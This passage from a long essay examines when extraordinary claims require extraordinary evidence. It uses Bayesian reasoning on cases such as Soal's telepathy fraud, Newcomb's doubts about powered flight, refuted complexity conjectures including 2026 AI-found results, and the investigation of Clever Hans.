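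The calculation leaves out everything else that could have produced the report. The records might contain mistakes. Stewart might have used a small mirror to fool the experimenters. The experimenters might have failed to report her bad days, or invented the whole experiment. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", even when nobody meant to deceive. If some form of deception would produce the reported score about as easily as real telepathy would, the score can't help us choose between them. For telepathy to become probable, its prior probability must be greater than that of all the forms of deception added together. Jaynes thought each form alone was more probable than telepathy, so an experiment of this kind could never convince him.

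A larger score would only have made deception more probable. Jaynes put the prior probability of telepathy at about one in ten billion. Suppose a reader agrees with him and gives deception one chance in a thousand. After about 800 guesses at Stewart's success rate, deception would be about as probable as chance, and after about 1,600 it would be a thousand times more probable. By the end of the experiment, the reader would be almost certain of deception, and the probability of telepathy would have risen to about one in ten million. Laplace had similarly noticed that when people told of miracles, their telling made it more probable that they were lying or mistaken.

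The blog Crystal Prison Zone describes the same problem with an imaginary study of astrology and personality. A reader expects a few marginal results and instead finds very strong correlations on every measure. At face value, the data are powerful evidence for astrology, but the claim that a study found such data is a second extraordinary claim that also needs support. The blog suggests that researchers publish their raw data and the programs that processed them, preferably uploading the data automatically to a public server as they collect them.

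Some people thought the doubters were being unfair to Soal. In 1955 George Price argued that Soal could have committed fraud in several ways if he had worked with two other participants. The psychologist Paul Meehl and the philosopher Michael Scriven replied in *Compatibility of Science and ESP* (1956) that Price had assumed both that extrasensory perception contradicts modern science and that modern science is complete and correct. They compared him to someone who might have called the physicists Michelson and Morley liars because their results conflicted with the physics of the day. Truzzi similarly complained in *On the Extraordinary* (1978) that presuming fraud without evidence is unfalsifiable and has no place in science.

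Meehl and Scriven's argument is a reason to raise the prior probability of telepathy. But telepathy could be compatible with physics and still be less probable than a mistake or a trick. Truzzi's complaint is fair when a critic announces that Soal must have cheated and refuses to consider any evidence that he didn't. It doesn't apply to a critic who merely gives fraud some probability, because others can test for fraud by repeating the experiment without the original experimenter or by examining the records.

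Researchers eventually examined Soal's records and exposed his earlier experiments with another subject, Basil Shackleton, as Scott (1988) describes in *S.G. Soal*. These experiments had looked unusually secure, with many witnesses and copies of the score sheets posted to the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad. In 1956 Soal admitted that he had lost the originals. In 1960 he published a participant's report that she had seen him change ones into fours and fives. Scott and a colleague found statistical signs of such changes in three of the 40 sittings, including the one in which she had made the report.

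Most parapsychologists continued to defend Soal until Betty Markwick published her analysis in 1978. She found that he had reused long runs of target numbers from earlier sessions. Some of the repeated runs contained extra digits, and Shackleton had nearly always guessed these correctly. The obvious explanation was that Soal had inserted them to match the guesses.

This didn't directly discredit Stewart's scores, since Markwick had studied only the Shackleton data. Psi Encyclopedia's *Samuel George Soal* reports that in 2000 the researcher Donald West asked her to help him examine the Stewart records. Most of the score sheets and nearly all the guess sheets turned out to be altered copies. The copies carried the imprint of digits written on other sheets, and Soal had sometimes started to write "50" in the date on a sheet from the 1940s before correcting it. His co-worker Frederick Bateman,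 when shown one copy, said his signature on it was forged. West and Markwick published their findings in 2018. According to the Society for Psychical Research's *Dr Soal*, they described Soal's experiments as the most impressive evidence for telepathy ever produced in the United Kingdom.

The sheets from four sessions in which Stewart guessed from Antwerp look like genuine originals, but she had posted her guesses to Soal, who could have steamed the envelopes open. Only one other experimenter tested her, and Stewart scored at chance, though by then she had reportedly lost her powers. Soal's experiments are therefore no reason to think Stewart had any telepathic ability, though we don't know that she had none.

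Jaynes points out that the same reasoning can lead people to disbelieve someone who is telling the truth. He and his student G. L. Bretthorst had developed a new way to analyse signals, such as those from nuclear magnetic resonance, a technique for studying molecules. He thought other scientists would have immediately believed a claim of a 50 per cent improvement. But the method improved the resolution by orders of magnitude, and when they said so, people found it easier to believe that they were charlatans. Repeating the claim more forcefully would have increased the disbelief, so they gave away their computer programs to let doubters try the method on their own data. In time, other scientists accepted it.

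### Deming's objection

Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, argues that scientists misuse the maxim to dismiss ideas that are merely new or unpopular. In 2007 a group of geologists proposed that a comet or asteroid had struck North America 12,900 years ago and caused sudden climate cooling. Their evidence included glass spherules and high levels of iridium in sediments of the right age. Two critics called this an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence and warned that spectacular stories use up the public's trust in science. Deming replies that considering alternative theories is essential to science.

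He proposes a strict definition, which he attributes to Hume. A claim is extraordinary only if a massive amount of evidence supports its exact opposite, and extraordinary evidence is a very large number of observations. If people have seen lead fall a million times, it would take a million and one observations to establish that lead can float in the air. The claim that someone could build a heavier-than-air flying machine wasn't extraordinary, because the heavy objects people had seen fall, such as stones, didn't have wings or engines.

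Deming is right that novelty alone doesn't make a claim improbable. In 1900, no machine had flown across the Atlantic, but that was little evidence of whether one could. The critic has to explain why the earlier cases are relevant to the new one.

But Deming's definition doesn't fit everything Hume wrote. Hume discusses an Indian prince who refused to believe reports of frost because he had only ever lived in a warm climate. The prince had no evidence that water stays liquid in cold places, so by Deming's definition, the claim that it freezes there shouldn't have been extraordinary to him. Yet Hume calls it "extraordinary" and says it required "pretty strong testimony", because nothing in the prince's experience resembled a liquid suddenly turning hard. Hume reserved "miraculous" for events that contradict uniform experience in the same circumstances, which is closer to what Deming means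 by "extraordinary".

Counting observations is also a poor way to weigh them. Hume did recommend subtracting the smaller number of experiments from the larger, so Deming has some support for his reading. But if a million reliable observations showed lead falling and a hundred thousand showed it floating, they would show that lead usually falls and sometimes floats. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* uses a simple model in which the probability of an exception after *n* uniform cases is 1/(*n* + 2), or about one in a million after a million falls. Three independent observers could overcome those odds if each was a thousand times more likely to report a floating piece of lead when there was one than when there wasn't. Their combined likelihood ratio would be a billion, making the odds about a thousand to one in favour. This calculation would not apply to observers who saw the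 same conjuror, because their reports would not be independent.

Deming takes his definition furthest with cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can produce heat at ordinary temperatures. He says that earlier failures count against a new experiment only if the apparatus and circumstances were identical in every respect. If any detail differs, he counts one success for cold fusion and no failures. But no two experiments are identical in every respect, so by this rule hardly any claim would be extraordinary. The rule also ignores the possibility that the experimenters measured the heat wrongly, which they could have done on their first attempt. A single success under unchecked conditions may tell us little about whether the result came from fusion or a measurement error.

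A better test is whether the differences are relevant. Deming applies this test himself when he distinguishes an aeroplane from a stone by its engine and wings rather than the colour of its paint. We should likewise give less weight to failures with an old apparatus if the new one differs in a way that could plausibly produce heat.

The Bayesian reading answers two of Deming's other complaints. He worries that the maxim creates a special kind of evidence for unpopular claims, but Bayes' rule treats every claim the same way and only the prior probabilities differ. He also objects that "extraordinary" is a matter of opinion. The rule doesn't determine whether an opinion is reasonable, but it at least makes people put a number on it, so that others can see how much evidence would change it.

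### Where the prior probabilities come from

*Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence (ECREE), Part 1*, a post on the blog Secular Frontier, defines an extraordinary claim as one whose prior probability is far below a half. It accepts that this probability will vary between people because they have different background information. A healing attributed to the Virgin Mary will seem less improbable to a Catholic than to someone who thinks nature is all there is. The post suggests that both sides write down the background beliefs they are relying on. This might show that they actually disagree about something else, though it wouldn't settle the argument.

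Truzzi wanted scientists to judge how extraordinary a claim is by how much it conflicts with existing theory, not by how strange it sounds. He was surprised that many of them found telepathy more reasonable than Bigfoot, the giant ape that some people believe lives in North America. A new species of ape would change little in zoology, whereas telepathy would force psychologists to rethink much of their subject. Truzzi's test helps correct for the feeling that a claim is silly, but it doesn't give an exact probability, and a claim that conflicts with a poorly supported theory may not be very improbable.

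Past data can justify a very low prior. *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* (2023) argues that a strong preference for one hypothesis is reasonable when extensive earlier data supports it, but usually inappropriate for an experimenter working at the frontier of knowledge. In our example, if thousands of dogs had failed well-designed arithmetic tests, we would have good reason to start at 0.001 or lower. If nobody had tested a dog before, we would need some other reason to start that low.

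A new argument can also change a prior without any new observation. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* describes how its author once thought it extremely improbable that an earlier technological species had lived on Earth, because he assumed it would have left obvious traces. He still thinks it improbable, but no longer puts the probability so close to zero. He warns against confusing the claim that a prior is too low with the claim that the evidence has made something nearly certain. For example, an enthusiast may be right that scientists dismiss talking dogs too quickly and still be wrong about his own dog.

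People can reach agreement even if their priors differ, as long as the differences are reasonable. Suppose a sceptic accepts all our other figures but gives the dog only one chance in 100,000 of being able to add. After the uncontrolled success and one controlled success, he would be about 4 per cent sure that it can, compared with our 82 per cent. After a second controlled success, he would be about 80 per cent sure. Although his prior was a hundred times lower than ours, he needs only one more controlled success to reach roughly the same opinion. If his prior were zero, no test could change his mind, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

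We also need prior probabilities for the rival explanations, including ones that nobody has thought of. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) deals with this problem in physics. For each piece of evidence that its main theories could explain, it adds the hypothesis that some other theory explains it. Without such a hypothesis, the listed theories would get too much credit just because nobody had considered any others.

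We can do the same for the dog. Suppose we take 0.01 from luck and give it to "some other explanation", and assume this would produce a success half the time, whether or not the test is controlled. After the dog passes the controlled test, the probability that it can add is about 23 per cent instead of 82. A doubter can lower it further by choosing larger numbers. But an unspecified explanation gives us little reason to expect six correct answers in a row, especially with the owner out of the room, so he needs to explain why it would produce them as often as half the time.

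## How much weight does an earlier verdict of impossibility deserve?

In 1775, the Paris Academy of Sciences resolved to stop examining perpetual motion machines. It also stopped considering solutions to three ancient problems that had to be solved with only a straightedge and compass: trisecting an angle, doubling a cube and making a square with the same area as a circle. The members had a long record of worthless submissions, but they couldn't prove that any of these feats was impossible. Physicists had yet to formulate the conservation of energy, which rules out perpetual motion. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that nobody can double a cube or trisect every angle with those tools, and Ferdinand von Lindemann proved the same of squaring the circle in 1882.

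The Academy was right about all four, but its verdicts deserved more weight as the grounds for them improved. In 1776, the case against someone who claimed to have squared the circle was that everyone before him had failed, but by 1883 there was a proof that it was impossible, so a mathematician could safely assume that he had made a mistake.

| Grounds for the verdict | Example | What a genuine success would overturn | Prior probability of success |
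|---|---|---|---|
| A proof | No program can predict, for every program, whether it will stop | The proof or one of its assumptions | Practically zero |
| A well-tested law of nature | No machine can do work forever without fuel | The law and much that depends on it | Practically zero where experimenters have tested the law, higher elsewhere |
| Repeated failure | Nobody can build a powered aeroplane, because everyone who tried has failed | The belief that people had tried every promising method | A few per cent after many different attempts |
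| A simple mechanism | A machine that only follows rules can't do anything new | An assumption about what simple parts can do together | Hardly lower than before, unless someone derives the limit from the mechanism |
| An expert conjecture | No method of multiplication can beat a certain speed | The conjecture and any results that rely on it | Perhaps 1 to 20 per cent |
| A definition | A machine can't speak, because speech includes thought | Nothing, unless people change the definition | Zero, but only for the claim as defined |

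The 1/(*n* + 2) rule for exceptions gives about a 2 per cent chance of success after fifty independent failures. If the fifty inventors copied only five designs between them, it is better to set *n* to five, which raises the chance to about 14 per cent.

Bouillaud's verdict on the phonograph belongs in the last row. No sound from the machine could have refuted it, but it gave his colleagues no reason to doubt that the machine had reproduced a voice.

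### Proofs and laws

The halting problem, which goes back to a 1936 paper by the British mathematician Alan Turing, is to write a program that correctly predicts, for any program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose someone has written one, called H. We can then build a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to predict what that program would do with its own text as input. D then runs forever if H predicts that the program would stop, and stops if H predicts that it would run forever. When we give D its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D. Therefore, no program can solve the halting problem.

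A reader of Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, points out in a comment that this short proof rules out infinitely many possible programs, however slow. No number of failed attempts could do that. But the proof rules out only a program that handles every case. Programmers have tools that correctly predict whether many ordinary programs will stop, and anyone who cites Turing to dismiss such a tool has misunderstood what he proved.

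A law of nature gives less certainty than a proof. As Deming points out, laws are generalisations from the evidence so far, and Newton's mechanics seemed accurate for more than two centuries before physicists found it fails at very high speeds. It still works for bridges and trains. A law therefore deserves most weight under conditions where experimenters have tested it. Inventors of perpetual motion machines usually build them from wheels, weights and magnets, which physicists have tested about as thoroughly as anything.

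### Newcomb and the Wright brothers

A verdict can also rest on a sound law that doesn't forbid the thing in question. Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known astronomers in the United States, argued against powered flight in magazine articles of September 1901 and October 1903. His main argument was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so a machine large enough to carry a person would struggle to stay up. He thought a useful one would require a new metal or a new force. He also asked how the pilot could ever stop, since only speed kept the machine in the air.

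Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, seemed to be proving Newcomb right when his piloted machine fell into the Potomac River on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December. On 17 December, eight weeks after Newcomb's second article, Orville and Wilbur Wright made four powered flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. The longest lasted 59 seconds.

Newcomb's geometry was correct, but lift increases with the square of the speed, so the doubled machine can support twice as much weight on each square foot of wing by flying about 1.4 times as fast. A large machine also doesn't have to be an exact copy of a small one. Newcomb's verdict therefore depended on a guess about how much strength and power engineers could get from known materials. The Wrights proved that guess wrong without contradicting any law of physics.

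Many people then refused to believe that the Wrights had flown. In January 1905 an eyewitness account appeared in the magazine *Gleanings in Bee Culture*. That October, Wilbur flew 24 miles in circles over a field near Dayton, Ohio. *Scientific American* doubted the story in January 1906, reasoning that American reporters would surely have found out about anything so sensational. In February the Paris edition of the *New York Herald* declared that the brothers were either "fliers or liars".

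The editors treated an absence of news as evidence, and they overestimated how hard reporters had looked. They then wrote to witnesses the Wrights had named, and in April they reported that the witnesses confirmed the flights. Many Europeans still doubted the flights until Wilbur flew in public near Le Mans on 8 August 1908.

The doubters could fairly ask for a demonstration, because the Wrights made no flights between October 1905 and May 1908 and wouldn't show the machine to buyers who hadn't signed a contract. The Wrights were afraid that competitors would copy it, but they were also withholding the best evidence for their claim. The doubters had much less reason to conclude that the earlier flights had never happened, since several named people said they had seen them, and gliders had been carrying people since the 1890s.

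### Turing on disabilities

Newcomb gave an argument for his verdict, but in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing discussed verdicts that people usually offered without any support. He called them "arguments from various disabilities". The speaker grants that machines may do everything mentioned so far, but insists that no machine will ever do X. Turing's examples of X included being kind, having a sense of humour, learning from experience, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new.

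Turing thought most of these verdicts were generalisations from experience. A man sees thousands of machines that are ugly, built for one narrow purpose, and useless for anything even slightly different, so he concludes that all machines must be like that. Turing compared him to English children who decide that "everybody speaks English, and that it is silly to learn French".

The man in Turing's example has seen many machines, but they were too much alike. Turing traced many of their limits to their tiny storage capacity, and noted that even a thousand digits of storage had been very rare until fairly recently. We can therefore learn little from their failures about a machine with far more storage.

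The argument that a mechanism is too simple often has the same weakness. In his 1936 paper, Turing described a machine that reads and writes one symbol at a time and, with enough time and storage, can carry out any calculation that a digital computer can. The objection that a machine "only" manipulates symbols therefore applies to every digital computer, so we can't use it to determine which tasks are beyond a particular one. The argument is much better when we can derive the limit from the mechanism, as we can with the phonograph and its furrow.

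Turing explained why people believed these verdicts, but a belief held for poor reasons can still be true. His explanation removes one reason for a low prior probability, but anyone who says that a machine has a sense of humour must still produce some evidence. Someone who concludes from ten years of progress that machines will soon do everything is also generalising from a narrow sample.

A verdict about existing machines can be sound if it comes with a date. The business scholar Ethan Mollick, quoted by Willison (2024), advises organisations to keep an "impossibility list" of tasks that AI can almost do, and to retry them whenever the models change. His example in July 2024 was that no AI could create a satisfying puzzle or mystery.

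### Limits that nobody has proved

In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) describes how researchers then tried to show that it was the shortest. By June they had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, 69 fewer than Helsgaun's. In May 2004 they proved that his route was the shortest, after computations that would have taken one machine about 85 years. Someone who said in 2003 that no shorter route was possible would have been right, but couldn't yet have proved it.

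Many limits in computer science are unproved in this way. Fortnow explains why in Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018). One fast method is enough to show that a task is easy, but showing that it is hard requires ruling out infinitely many methods.

The school method for multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*² single-digit multiplications. Around 1956, the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could do fundamentally better. He thought that if a shortcut existed, someone would have found it in the thousands of years that people had been multiplying (David Harvey, *We've found a quicker way to multiply really big numbers*, The Conversation). In 1960 he organised a seminar in Moscow to prove the conjecture. Within a week a student, Anatoly Karatsuba, had refuted it, and the seminar soon ended (Lipton 2019, *Network Coding Yields Lower Bounds*).

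To multiply 23 by 47, the school method uses four products: 2 × 4, 2 × 7, 3 × 4 and 3 × 7. Karatsuba's method uses three: 2 × 4 = 8, 3 × 7 = 21 and (2 + 3) × (4 + 7) = 55. Subtracting 8 and 21 from 55 leaves 26, which is the sum of 2 × 7 and 3 × 4. The answer is 800 + 260 + 21 = 1,081. For longer numbers, he split each number in half and did the same with the halves. Doubling the number of digits then triples the work instead of quadrupling it. Most people who multiplied numbers over thousands of years were just trying to get the answer, but Kolmogorov had counted their work as a search for a faster method.

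In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured a limit of about *n* log *n* steps. For numbers with a billion digits, that is about 21 billion steps, compared with a billion billion for the school method. This conjecture had better support than Kolmogorov's. Specialists spent decades looking for faster methods and got steadily closer to *n* log *n*, until Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached it in 2019. cp4space's *Complexity of integer multiplication almost solved* notes that other researchers proved circuits for multiplication can't beat the limit, provided that another conjecture, about sending data through networks, is true. Harvey wrote that he would be very surprised if the limit turned out to be wrong, but that we shouldn't forget what happened to Kolmogorov.

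On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a method, found by one of its models, that takes slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) quotes a summary describing this as probably the most shocking of the hundreds of results the company released that day. The earlier proof had made the limit look more secure than it was, because the limit still depended on a conjecture.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

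A second conjectured limit was overturned that month. It concerned a logic problem called 3-SAT, which Port explains in *OpenAI tehisaru kummutas eksponentsiaalse aja hüpoteesi* using the example of a party. A host has *n* possible guests and a list of conditions. Each condition offers up to three options, such as "Ann comes, Ben stays away or Carla comes", and at least one must be true. The host must find a guest list that meets every condition or show that none exists. Ten people allow about 1,000 possible lists, and 266 allow more lists than there are atoms in the known universe.

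Good methods avoid checking most of the lists. In August 2026 the fastest took about 1.307^*n* steps for *n* guests, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026). Ignoring smaller factors, that is about 650,000 steps for 50 guests, compared with a million billion possible lists. But each extra guest still multiplied the work by about 1.3. About 25 years earlier, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which no method can bring this factor below some fixed number greater than one.

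The main evidence was a long record of failure. Beame (2024) wrote in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting* that after more than 50 years of effort, the best methods for such problems still took exponential time in the worst case and barely improved on brute force. One journal article claimed to prove that SAT, the general form of the problem, requires exponential time. Allender and Williams (2025) replied in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that the claimed proof made an unwarranted assumption about all possible methods.

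On 25 October 2026, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) asked on their blog when it is plausible that a result is optimal. The next day, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI's model had found its proof on 16 October, and the company checked it by computer the following day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. With the new method, the average factor for each guest approaches one as the number of guests grows, so there is no fixed minimum above one.

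The hypothesis deserved more weight than Kolmogorov's conjecture, because skilled people had actually searched for a faster method. But Ryan Williams of MIT had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, and in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) he says he felt vindicated. Paturi says he was surprised. When a leading researcher who knows the same failed attempts still doubts the verdict, outsiders shouldn't put the chance of success close to zero.

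Belief in a limit can also discourage people from testing it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a central conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggests in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that people had probably made less progress because they believed the conjecture. Andrew Sutherland, another mathematician, told the magazine that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. Mathematicians may therefore have spent far less than eighty years looking for a counterexample.

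### Should past mistakes weaken the next verdict?

People who know these stories sometimes argue that experts have wrongly called things impossible so often that their next verdict deserves little weight. Computer scientists have had this argument over P versus NP. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve reasonably fast, and NP contains those for which it can check a proposed proof of "yes" reasonably fast. Most researchers believe that some NP problems, including 3-SAT, are not in P. In 2018 Emanuele Viola wrote that he believed P and NP were equal, partly because earlier results had surprised the field.

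Fortnow replied that Viola was choosing a few surprises and ignoring the vast majority of theorems, which had turned out as expected. He compared this to thinking a lottery ticket will probably win because other tickets have won. Fortnow also wrote that there had been no surprises on that scale since the early 1990s. That is no longer true, but his objection to counting only the surprises is still a good one.

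Suppose experts have declared 1,000 things impossible and have been wrong about 50 of them. A writer who remembers 40 of the mistakes and only 10 of the correct verdicts will think experts are wrong 80 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 5 per cent. Suppose also that 600 of the verdicts relied on proofs or well-tested laws, and only one of those verdicts was wrong. The error rate is then about 0.2 per cent for that group and 12 per cent for the other 400. To judge a new verdict, we should use the rate for verdicts with similar grounds.

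Correct verdicts of impossibility are easy to forget because nobody reports that they have held for another year. They are also hard to count. If each failed perpetual motion machine confirms a separate verdict, the experts have an excellent record, but if all the machines test the same verdict, they add only one success. Mistakes are hard to count for the same reason. Hundreds of studies relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so its refutation could count as one mistake or as hundreds. Some verdicts that appear to have held may also fail later, just as a count made in September 2026 would have included the hypothesis among the successes.

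The AI results of October 2026 don't give us a reliable error rate either. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and the model solved at least 372. But the company released no data on which problems the model couldn't solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Solving a problem also doesn't necessarily refute a verdict. The 372 included a major advance towards proving the Riemann hypothesis, which most mathematicians already believed.

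The mistakes also vary in size. Karatsuba beat Kolmogorov's limit by a wide margin, but the 2026 method beats *n* log *n* only slightly. Researchers had also conjectured that the obvious method for finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, which takes about *n*² steps, was the best possible. Grønlund and Pettie refuted this in *Threesomes, Degenerates, and Love Triangles* (2014) with slightly faster methods, so researchers restated the conjecture to allow small savings. An engineer who had used the *n* log *n* or *n*² limit for a rough estimate would hardly have noticed the change.

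Experts can also be too optimistic. Many expected to find ways of multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers in little more than *n*² steps. OpenAI's results of 6 October 2026 included a method that takes about *n*^2.25 steps. In November the company proved that no method can have a lower exponent, a result NDTV described in *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years*. If we include such cases, the record shows that experts make mistakes about unproved limits, but not that they usually judge too many things impossible.

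One refuted verdict can still be strong evidence against another if the two are logically connected. If P equals NP, the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, because 3-SAT could then be solved in polynomial time, and the hypothesis says it takes exponential time. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that P equals NP and a 10 per cent chance that the hypothesis is false. The 10 per cent includes the 2, so if she learns only that the hypothesis is false, she should raise her probability that P equals NP to 2 ÷ 10, or 20 per cent.

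She has other evidence to consider, though. The new method is still far too slow to put 3-SAT in P. Eurasia Review also mentions a result from the same autumn that separates VP from VNP, two algebraic counterparts of P and NP, which makes it somewhat more likely that P and NP differ too. There is also evidence from a variant of the party problem in which every condition has exactly three options. A host who tosses a coin for each guest will meet seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that if a fast method could guarantee noticeably more than that, even only in cases where some list meets every condition, P would equal NP. Researchers have found fast methods that reach seven-eighths but none that get past it, which is hard to explain if P equals NP.

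Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, found such evidence strong enough to agree with Scott Aaronson that in any other science, "P is not equal to NP" would by now be a law of nature. Yet Williams put the chance that P equals NP at 20 per cent, which Fortnow considered nearly 20 points too high. These two experts knew the same failures and theorems but disagreed by a factor of perhaps twenty or more, so anyone who cites "the experts" for a low prior probability should say which ones.

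The failure rate of past verdicts with similar grounds can change how much evidence a claimant needs. Suppose a critic gives a claim a 0.1 per cent chance of being true, then learns that 5 per cent of verdicts with grounds like his have failed, and adopts that figure. By Bayes' rule, he should now need only about a fiftieth as much evidence to reach the same confidence in the claim. An inventor of a perpetual motion machine can't reduce the evidence needed by citing the Wright brothers, because Newcomb's verdict against powered flight depended on a guess about engines and materials, while the verdict against perpetual motion depends on the conservation of energy.

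## In animal research, must the simpler explanation be beaten first?

Many psychologists assume that an animal can't reason or count unless the evidence shows otherwise. If a dog opens a gate or a bee picks the right number of dots, they ask whether the animal could have done it by trial and error or by following some cue. Anyone who credits the animal with more has to rule these explanations out first. Psychologists usually justify this approach with a rule that the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan published in 1894, and illustrate it with Clever Hans, a horse that became famous in Berlin in 1904.

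### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten spent four years teaching his horse Hans to answer questions by tapping a hoof, rewarding him with carrots and bread. Hans appeared to add, multiply, read, tell the date and recognise musical notes. He also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which made an ordinary circus trick seem less likely. Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911) explains how he and his colleagues found out what the horse was doing. In the introduction, the psychologist Carl Stumpf, who led the investigation, recalls that he was ready to believe Hans could think, but only once a careful examination showed that nothing else would explain the facts.

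In September 1904, a commission of thirteen men, including Stumpf and a circus manager named Busch, investigated only whether anyone was deliberately helping the horse. In one test, von Osten bent down behind the questioner, where Hans couldn't see him, and Hans still got nearly everything right. In another, the zoologist Carl Georg Schillings gave Hans a number and left. Von Osten, who hadn't heard it, then came in and asked Hans to calculate with it. Hans did less well and usually just tapped the number again.

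On 12 September, the commission reported that it had found no tricks, and no unintentional signals of any familiar kind. Many people took this to mean that Hans could think, although the commission had only recommended further research. Nobody had yet tested Hans with a question whose answer was unknown to everyone present. Schillings began to do so later that month, and soon gave up his own belief that the horse could think.

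Oskar Pfungst, who worked at Stumpf's institute, ran the main experiments in October and November. He compared how Hans answered when the questioner knew the solution and when nobody did. To test reading, someone showed Hans a numbered card without letting any of the people see the number. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Pfungst then repeated each sum with the numbers known to the questioner.

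| Task | Correct when nobody knew the answer | Correct when the questioner knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numbers | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Finding a written word | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Hans tapped 14 times when von Osten showed him an 8 without looking at it, and eight times when von Osten knew the card was an 8. The horse's mood can't easily explain the difference, because Pfungst alternated the two kinds of test. Von Osten had warned the commission that Hans might play a prank if he realised his master didn't know the answer. For pranks to explain the results, though, Hans would have had to detect his questioner's ignorance almost every time, and he could hardly have done that without some cue from the questioner.

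These tests ruled out unaided arithmetic without identifying the cue, so they worked even though Stumpf had guessed the cue wrongly. He expected a faint, involuntary whisper through the nose, and he didn't believe that a horse could see movements that a circus manager had missed. Pfungst found that the questioner could get the right answer without asking the question, aloud or silently, so Hans must have been receiving the cue while he tapped.

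Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans got only two of 35 answers right when the questioner stood out of sight. With the blinders still on, he got 89 per cent of 56 right when the questioner stepped into view. Pfungst counted another 11 tests separately because he couldn't tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Such doubtful cases had misled people who used smaller blinders. In one series with the smaller blinders, Hans got 24 per cent of 25 answers right when he definitely couldn't see the questioner, and 72 per cent of 39 when he might have. Von Osten counted the doubtful tests as ones in which Hans couldn't see, so Hans seemed to be right about half the time with his view blocked.

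Pfungst saw that von Osten leaned forward very slightly after asking a question, as people did to watch the hoof, and that this started Hans tapping. At the right number, von Osten's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Observers timed the questioners and the horse with stopwatches, and Pfungst estimated that Hans reacted about 0.3 seconds after the jerk. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. Hans even started tapping when Pfungst bent down to write a note.

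The questioners didn't know they were making these movements. Pfungst had made them himself before he discovered them, and he still did afterwards whenever he concentrated hard on a number.

The people who doubted Hans were right, but Pfungst didn't simply presume they were. He showed that Hans failed without the cue and succeeded with the cue alone. His explanation also credited Hans with a different surprising ability, since Stumpf had thought a horse's eyesight too poor to pick up such a cue.

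Stumpf went further in his report of 9 December. He argued that if four years of patient teaching had produced no trace of conceptual thought, then philosophers were right that animals up to and including the hoofed mammals are incapable of it. The argument is weak because it rests on one horse. Von Osten had also rewarded Hans for stopping at the right moment, which Hans could do by watching people, so even a horse with some ability to count would have had little reason to use it.

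### What Morgan meant

Morgan's Canon is the rule that we shouldn't explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. Morgan had watched his dog learn to open a gate. The dog happened to lift the latch with his head, got out, and eventually learned to do it again. Someone who saw only the finished performance might have thought the dog understood how the latch worked.

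Morgan also applied the rule to a claim by George Romanes, an early writer on animal intelligence, that dogs have a general idea of "good-for-eating" apart from any particular food. Curry (2023) explains in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief* that Morgan replied that a dog need only recognise particular things as edible. Morgan knew of no evidence that dogs could think about edibility by itself, so he credited them only with recognising food, which is still a mental capacity.

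Later psychologists often took the Canon to mean that the simplest explanation is best. Morgan had already rejected this reading. He thought it was often simplest to explain an animal's behaviour as we would explain a person's, and he wrote that "surely the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of truth". Thomas (2019) reports in *Morgan's Canon* that 18 of the 32 textbooks he checked on the history of psychology made this mistake. Behaviourists, who tried to explain behaviour without mentioning mental states, made the Canon even stricter. In 1938 B. F. Skinner praised Morgan for dispensing with such states in animals, although Morgan had not done so.

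Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, distinguishes four rules that go by Morgan's name. Suppose we see a dog open a gate, and trial and error would explain its success as well as an understanding of latches would. Under the Prohibitive Canon, we may never say that the dog understands, whatever it does next. Under the Conservative Canon, we conclude for now that it learned by trial and error. Under the Restraining Canon, we don't say that it understands until we have ruled out trial and error, but we needn't conclude that it doesn't. The Cautionary Canon only reminds us that people have overestimated animals before.

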